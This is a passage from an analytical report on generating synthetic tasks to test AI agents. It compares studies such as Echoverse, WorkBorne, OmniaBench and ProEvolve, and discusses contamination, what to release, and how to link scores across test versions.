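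Automatic generation also leaves out work that is hard to mark. Suppose Ana returns *Emma* and asks what she might enjoy next. Librarians often get this question, but nothing in the database distinguishes a good recommendation from a bad one. A model judge could mark the answer against a rubric, but such judges make errors, so a tester who wants reliable verdicts will probably drop the task. If every task has to end in a checkable state, even a perfect score doesn't show whether an agent can do the parts of a librarian's job that can't be checked this way.

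### Shallow and deep copies of websites

*Echoverse* provides indirect evidence on which synthetic environments resemble real ones in the ways that matter. Pandya, Gupta and colleagues at Microsoft Research built imitation applications to train agents that work in a web browser, then tested the agents on real websites. They call an environment deep if an agent can complete every workflow its tasks need, with effects that a program can check. A holiday-home booking site is shallow if the agent can't set the number of guests, however many pages the site has.

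Two copies of Qwen3.5-9B were trained for two real sites, Allrecipes and Hugging Face. One was trained on short, self-contained tasks in shallow environments, and the other on tasks in deep environments, where an early action changes what the agent can do later. The table gives success rates on the live sites.

| Site | Base model | Trained in shallow environments | Trained in deep environments |
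|---|---|---|---|
| Allrecipes | 80% | 75% | 85% |
| Hugging Face | 48% | 48% | 65% |

There were 37 Hugging Face tasks, so the gain from training in deep environments rather than shallow ones was about six tasks. Pandya and colleagues also conclude that training in shallow environments can be worse than no training, but this rests on a five-point fall on Allrecipes, which is only about two tasks. The two training sets were similar in size but not exactly matched. Pandya and colleagues report that training in shallow environments left the agent with habits such as repeating actions that had no effect, which had never lowered its score on the easy tasks. These habits would not lower its score on a test made of shallow tasks either, so the agent could score well and then get stuck on a real site.

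Another of their experiments shows that scores on synthetic tasks can rise without a matching improvement on real websites. They increased the number of recorded runs used for training from 6,400 to about 20,000, without adding any environments. The average score on their own synthetic tasks kept rising. On live websites, the score barely changed on the WebVoyager benchmark (54.8% to 55.6%) and fell on Online-Mind2Web (40.1% to 37.2%).

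Some of this divergence is to be expected, because the imitation applications include email, banking and medical records, where the agent has to log in and change things, while in the live benchmarks it mostly has to find information on public sites. The live scores therefore don't show how well the agent would do on a real bank's website. Adding environments did improve the WebVoyager score, which is another reason for a tester to prefer many environments to many tasks in a few.

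### Starting from real work products

A generator can avoid inventing everything by starting with files that people have made. *WorkBorne* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that type commands at a terminal. A search agent first collects real code, data and documents from the web for one area of work. Another agent then chooses a kind of worker, some files to start from, and other files as an example of the finished work. It works out what the worker would have to do to get from the starting files to the finished ones. Further agents write the instruction, set up the workspace and draft a marking rubric.

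In one task, an engineer at an educational technology company has a simple flashcard application and a code library that schedules reviews. The agent must adapt the scheduling code so that the application shows each card at the right time. The average workspace contains 350 files, and 98.8% of all workspace files are direct copies of the collected material.

Zhou and colleagues compared three ways to build tasks, using 1,000 of each:

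| Method | Files per task | Average turns in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Write the instruction, then build the workspace | 10.8 | 25.9 |
| Start with real files, then write an instruction | 283.2 | 27.8 |
| Connect real starting files to a real example of the result | 347.3 | 44.5 |

Realistic starting files made almost no difference to how much work the agent did. When the generator had no example of the result to aim for, it tended to produce simple tasks, such as writing a summary. However, more turns don't make a task more realistic, and turn counts can be misleading when agents have no incentive to finish quickly.

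The requests are still invented. Both pieces of flashcard software exist, but perhaps nobody wanted to combine them. Claude Opus 4.6 built all the tasks and marked the attempts, so the tasks may reflect one model's idea of work despite the real files. They were made for training, and anyone using them as a test would need to check them more carefully. An organisation could make more realistic tasks from its own records. A library, for example, has emails that show how members phrased their requests and a loan history that shows what they borrowed.

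### Review by people and a small real sample

People who check generated tasks may favour easier ones. Gill and colleagues asked 16 language-technology researchers to compare generated items with human-written ones, without telling them which was which. In five of six comparisons, the reviewers preferred the generated items more often than the human-written ones, mostly by small margins, even though the generated set turned out to be easier. They judged 65% of the generated CondaQA questions valid, against 58% of the originals. Gill and colleagues think this is because the generated items were simpler and followed the guidelines more closely.

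Reviewers who check tasks one at a time can find unsound tasks, but they can't see what the set leaves out. It would help to mix generated requests with real ones and ask experienced staff to sort them. If staff can easily tell them apart, their reasons will show what to fix. Staff should also list common requests that are missing from the set. For example, a librarian would quickly notice if none of the requests asked for a book recommendation.

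The best check on prediction is to run the same agents on a small sample of real tasks. There is a precedent in ARES, a system for testing RAG that van Elburg and colleagues discuss. It uses 150 human labels for each subject area to calibrate its model judges, and its rankings agreed closely with the true ones. That calibrates the marking, though, whereas a tester of agents also needs to calibrate the tasks. At the library, this could work as follows:

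1. Draw 60 requests at random from the desk's records, remove personal details, and sort them by kind. The share of each kind gives the weights for the generated set.
2. Rebuild the starting state for each request, and have people decide what a correct outcome would be.
3. Run every agent on the real and generated requests, with the same software and limits.
4. Compare each agent's score on the real requests with its weighted score on the generated ones.

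If every agent scores about the same on the generated tasks as on real requests, the generated set can stand in for similar requests. If every agent does worse on real requests by about the same amount, the set can rank agents but can't predict their success rates. If the gap varies widely between agents, the set shouldn't be used to choose between them.

With 60 requests, a success rate of 70% has a standard error of about six points. A sample of this size can show a fall from 96% to 30%, but it can't separate agents a few points apart. The weights are also rough, because a kind of request that makes up 8% of the total would appear only about five times.

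### Epoch AI's test on its own work

The research group Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, including planning research projects and designing graphics, and judges the results by the standard it expects of its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. At the time, GPT-6 Astra was joint first on Epoch's index of benchmark results and Fable 5.1 was slightly behind (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

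*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a much bigger discrepancy in the next month's results. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level at the top of the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task.

A generated test would easily miss the weaknesses that Hong found. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. A program can check that a report contains the right numbers, but not that it leads with the most important one. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, so using a model to judge tasks that are hard to mark may be unreliable.

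Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmarks and real work diverge, including that benchmarks often cover only what is easy to grade and that developers sometimes train models for them. Both reasons apply to generated tasks, but the index isn't made up specifically of generated tasks, so the discrepancy is evidence about benchmarks in general. The work also comes from a single organisation. The October round had only 11 tasks, so a 55-point difference between two models on one task changes the gap between their averages by five points. The 17-point gap is therefore better evidence that two models can tie on benchmarks and differ at work than of how large such differences usually are.

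## Keeping the tasks unseen after release

If a tester picks a new random seed after an agent has finished training, the generator produces different tasks, and the agent is very unlikely to have memorised the answers. But the new tasks still come from the same families, and anyone who has the generator can train an agent on every family.

Suppose a library generator has 100 equally common families, each with 10,000 possible tasks, and a developer trains an agent on 500 tasks drawn at random. The chance that a fresh task exactly repeats one of the 500 is about 0.05%, but the chance that the agent has trained on at least one task from the same family is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%. The agent's score on fresh tasks is therefore poor evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar requests.

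A developer can get much the same practice without the test's own generator, by building a similar one.

### AgentOmnia and OmniaBench

In July 2026, Huawei's cloud division and its university partners published *OmniaBench*, the test with 354 narrow domains, and *AgentOmnia*, a project that trains an agent on generated tasks. Twelve of *OmniaBench*'s 16 authors also worked on *AgentOmnia*.

After filtering, the training set had 5,018 environments and 52,361 tasks. It used the same catalogue of domains as the test and the same lists of abilities and sources of difficulty, and its environments and tasks were built in similar ways.

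*AgentOmnia* reports removing duplicates between the test tasks and the training data. This keeps the exact test tasks out of training, but the paper doesn't report holding out any environments, domains or ways of making tasks. The training environments cover all 354 narrow domains, so the agent had practised in every domain on the test.

The team tested a small open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, before and after training it. Besides OmniaBench, they used τ²-bench, VitaBench (everyday services such as food delivery) and DeepPlanning (shopping and travel plans).

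| Test | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniaBench | 9.2% | 37.1% | 28.0 |
| τ²-bench | 56.0% | 75.8% | 19.8 |
| VitaBench | 21.3% | 37.6% | 16.3 |
| DeepPlanning | 5.0% | 16.3% | 11.3 |

The gains on the three outside tests are good evidence that the training carried over to tasks from other sources. The team cautions that the larger gain on OmniaBench should be interpreted in light of the shared catalogue and partly shared methods. Gains on tests with such different starting scores are hard to compare directly, but another agent's results also suggest that this overlap may have helped. Agents-A1, an open agent of similar size, scored 30.3% on OmniaBench, nearly seven points below the Huawei agent, but averaged 45.3% on the three outside tests, two points above it. The Huawei agent's practice on a similar generator would produce this pattern, but so might the newer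 base model behind Agents-A1, which was already better at planning.

The team also used the test to decide what to train on next. They analysed the agent's failures on OmniaBench, generated 121 environments and 804 tasks aimed at its weaknesses, trained it again, and retested it on the same 644 OmniaBench tasks. Its score rose from 37.1% to 38.5%, a gain of about nine tasks that could easily be chance. The average on the outside tests rose by 0.9 points. One round apparently did little to inflate the OmniaBench score, but a test used to guide training is no longer held out, and many rounds could inflate the score much more.

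The shared catalogue would make a proper hold-out easy. The team could train on environments from 80 of the 90 broad domains and report scores on the other ten separately.

### What to release

The tester of a new generator has to decide how much of it to publish. The main options trade openness and repeatability against protection.

| What the tester releases | Openness | Repeatability | Protection |
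|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | Anyone can inspect the rules, tasks and verifiers | Anyone can rerun the whole test | Fresh seeds prevent memorised answers, but developers can train on every family |
| The generator, without some of its families | Outsiders can inspect the method and the public families | Anyone can rerun the public part, but only the tester can rerun the rest | The private families stay new until they leak or someone guesses them |
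| Only the scores and an auditor's report | Outsiders have to trust the auditor | Only the tester and the auditor can rerun the test | The strongest, since developers can't practise on the generator's output |

Publishing everything suits research on training methods, where the experimenters control the training data and can hold out task families themselves. It is a poor choice for ranking commercial agents, because their developers seldom disclose what they trained on.

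For most tests, the best compromise is to publish the generator and keep some task families private. Outsiders can then find faults in the code, and the tester can compare scores on the public and private families. If the two sets are equally hard and an agent does much better on the public one, the agent has probably trained on the public families. The private families must differ in a way the published code doesn't reveal. The library's five tools allow so few sensible requests that a developer could list nearly all of them, so holding back one combination of tools would achieve little. A private rule or an unpublished set of tools would be harder to guess.

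Holding back individual tasks protects even less. According to *OmniaBench*, its 644-task subset should help limit contamination after public release. That can work only if either the subset or the other 787 tasks stay private, and even then the two parts share the same domains and methods.

With a private generator, outsiders can't tell whether the tasks are fair, or whether the tester changed them to favour one agent. An auditor can read the code, check a random sample of tasks and rerun some of the tests to check the scores. Before testing starts, the tester can also publish a hash of the code, which is a short string calculated from the files. Any later change to the code would change the hash, so the auditor can confirm that every agent faced the same generator. An audit matters most when one organisation builds both the test and an agent, as Huawei did.

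Tasks also become less private with use, because a company that runs its model on its own servers receives every task the tester sends and could keep them. A contract can forbid this, but it is safer not to reuse tasks. Replacements cost from a few cents each with ClawEnvKit to a few dollars with TASTE or AutoGym, although designing and checking new task families takes more human work.

Repeated scoring also gives away information. Suppose a developer submits 50 versions of an agent that are all equally good, and each score has a standard error of three points. On average, the best of the 50 scores will be nearly seven points above the true rate by luck alone. The tester can prevent this by limiting submissions or by using fresh tasks for the final score.

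### Changing the environment

New tasks in an old environment eventually stop being novel, so a tester may need to change the environment too. *The World Won't Stay Still* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes ProEvolve, a program that changes an environment in steps. It represents the environment as a graph. The points are pieces of information, such as a customer number or an order number, and the arrows are links or tools that lead from one to another. A language model proposes a change to the graph, and the program then updates the dependent records, tools and tests to match.

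ProEvolve makes changes of three kinds, always in the same order:

1. Add a capability. A shop might gain price alerts, and the library might gain `reserve_book`.
2. Add shortcuts. A single new tool might list all the refunds on an order, or find a member's overdue book from her name.
3. Remove tools. The shop's cart might stop working, or the library might lose `list_loans`, so that the agent has to use the shortcut.

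The program generates a task by picking a connected part of the current graph, creating the records the task needs, and writing the customer's instructions in stages. The tasks therefore use only what that version of the environment offers.

Li and colleagues started with one online shop, with 1,000 products and 51 tools, and produced 50 chains of changes to it. They count 200 environments and 3,000 task sandboxes (tasks with their own starting data). Each chain has four versions, but the first is always the original shop, so only 150 of the 200 are changed shops. Of these, 144 had no genuine faults in their tools, and the pipeline filtered out the faulty ones.

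Each chain added about 11 tools on average, and different chains had few new tools in common, but most of the original shop remained in every version. An agent that does well has therefore shown that it can cope with updates to a familiar kind of shop, but not that it can cope with an unfamiliar environment.

The table gives the average share of each task's stages that five models from 2025, all since superseded, completed.

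| Agent | Original shop | Capability added | Shortcuts added | Tools removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.45 |

Agents mostly coped with added capabilities. Shortcuts helped three agents and hurt two. When tools were removed, every agent except Gemini 2.5 Pro scored lower than in the original shop, and the average score fell from 0.52 to 0.42. GPT-5's tool calls per task rose from 8 to 21, which Li and colleagues attribute to its repeatedly trying tools that no longer worked.

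They argue that these comparisons isolate separate abilities because each version comes from a controlled change. But they drew new tasks for each version, so differences in task difficulty may have changed the scores. The shops with tools removed also contain the earlier additions and shortcuts, so comparing them with the original shop mixes all three changes.

The scores are noisy as well. In another experiment, the researchers gave agents records or summaries of work in earlier versions. The original shop has no earlier version, so neither should have affected the scores there. Yet between runs in that shop, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.53 without records and 0.68 with them, and Qwen3-235B scored 0.59 without summaries and 0.41 with them. All but two of the changes from the original shop in the table are smaller than both of these differences. In the shops with tools removed, records of earlier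 versions lowered the scores of four of the five agents. The outdated records may have misled them, but this could also be noise.

In a sample of Claude Opus 4.5's failed stages, about 20% to 25% were impossible because they required something that no tool could do, such as starting a live chat. The simulated customer doesn't move on until the agent completes a stage, so one impossible stage would also keep the agent from reaching any later stage. The share of impossible stages was about the same in all four versions, so they probably lowered the scores more than they distorted the comparisons.

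The reason for the other failures is unclear. The main text attributes most failures to wrong or obsolete tools, but the appendix attributes 55% to 65% of Claude's failures to not calling a tool it knew about. This was the most common fault even in the original shop.

Li and colleagues plan to release the environments and tasks under an open licence, which will let developers train on them. A method like ProEvolve protects a test only if the tester keeps making new versions.

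### Comparing scores across versions

Scores on two versions of a test aren't directly comparable, because one version may be harder. Suppose a library agent scored 80% last year on version 1, which had 400 tasks. This year the tester generates 400 new tasks with vaguer requests, and the developer's new agent scores 72%. The score could be lower because the requests are vaguer, even if the new agent is just as capable.

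To check, the tester reruns the old agent on version 2 and gives both agents the same private set of 100 tasks, which accompanies every version.

| Agent | Version 1 | Version 2 | Common tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent, last year | 80% | Not run | 75% |
| Old agent, this year | Not run | 60% | 75% |
| New agent, this year | Not run | 72% | 85% |

The old agent scored the same on the common tasks in both years, so nothing suggests that its model, its software or the simulated members changed. Its fall from 80% to 60% therefore probably means that version 2 is harder. The new agent beat it by 12 points on version 2 and by 10 points on the common tasks, so the new agent is better.

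The tester can also estimate what the new agent would have scored on version 1. The old agent's odds of success were 4 (80 to 20) on version 1 and 1.5 (60 to 40) on version 2, so the harder version divided its odds by 2.67. The new agent's odds on version 2 are 2.57 (72 to 28). If version 2 divides both agents' odds by the same factor, the new agent's odds on version 1 would be 2.57 × 2.67 = 6.86, a score of about 87%.

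That assumption is risky with only one old agent, because a new version may suit some agents better than others. In ProEvolve's shops with shortcuts, GPT-5 scored 21 points higher than in the original shop, while Qwen3-235B scored 13 points lower. A tester who reran only one of them would find the new version easier or harder depending on which they chose, so it is better to rerun several old agents from different developers.

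Companies also withdraw old models, which can leave the common tasks as the only link between versions. These tasks should have the same mix of families and difficulty as the full test. The tester also has to keep the old environment, because a task that needs `list_loans` can't run once that tool is removed. Even with 100 common tasks the comparison is rough, since the 10-point lead above has a standard error of nearly six points.

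The common tasks may eventually leak, because every agent attempts them. One warning sign is that a new agent leads older agents by much more on the common tasks than on fresh tasks. If the new library agent had led by 25 points on the common tasks and by only two on version 2, the tester should have suspected a leak and replaced the common set. Ideally, the tester will already have run the same agents on a spare set, so that later scores can still be linked to earlier ones.
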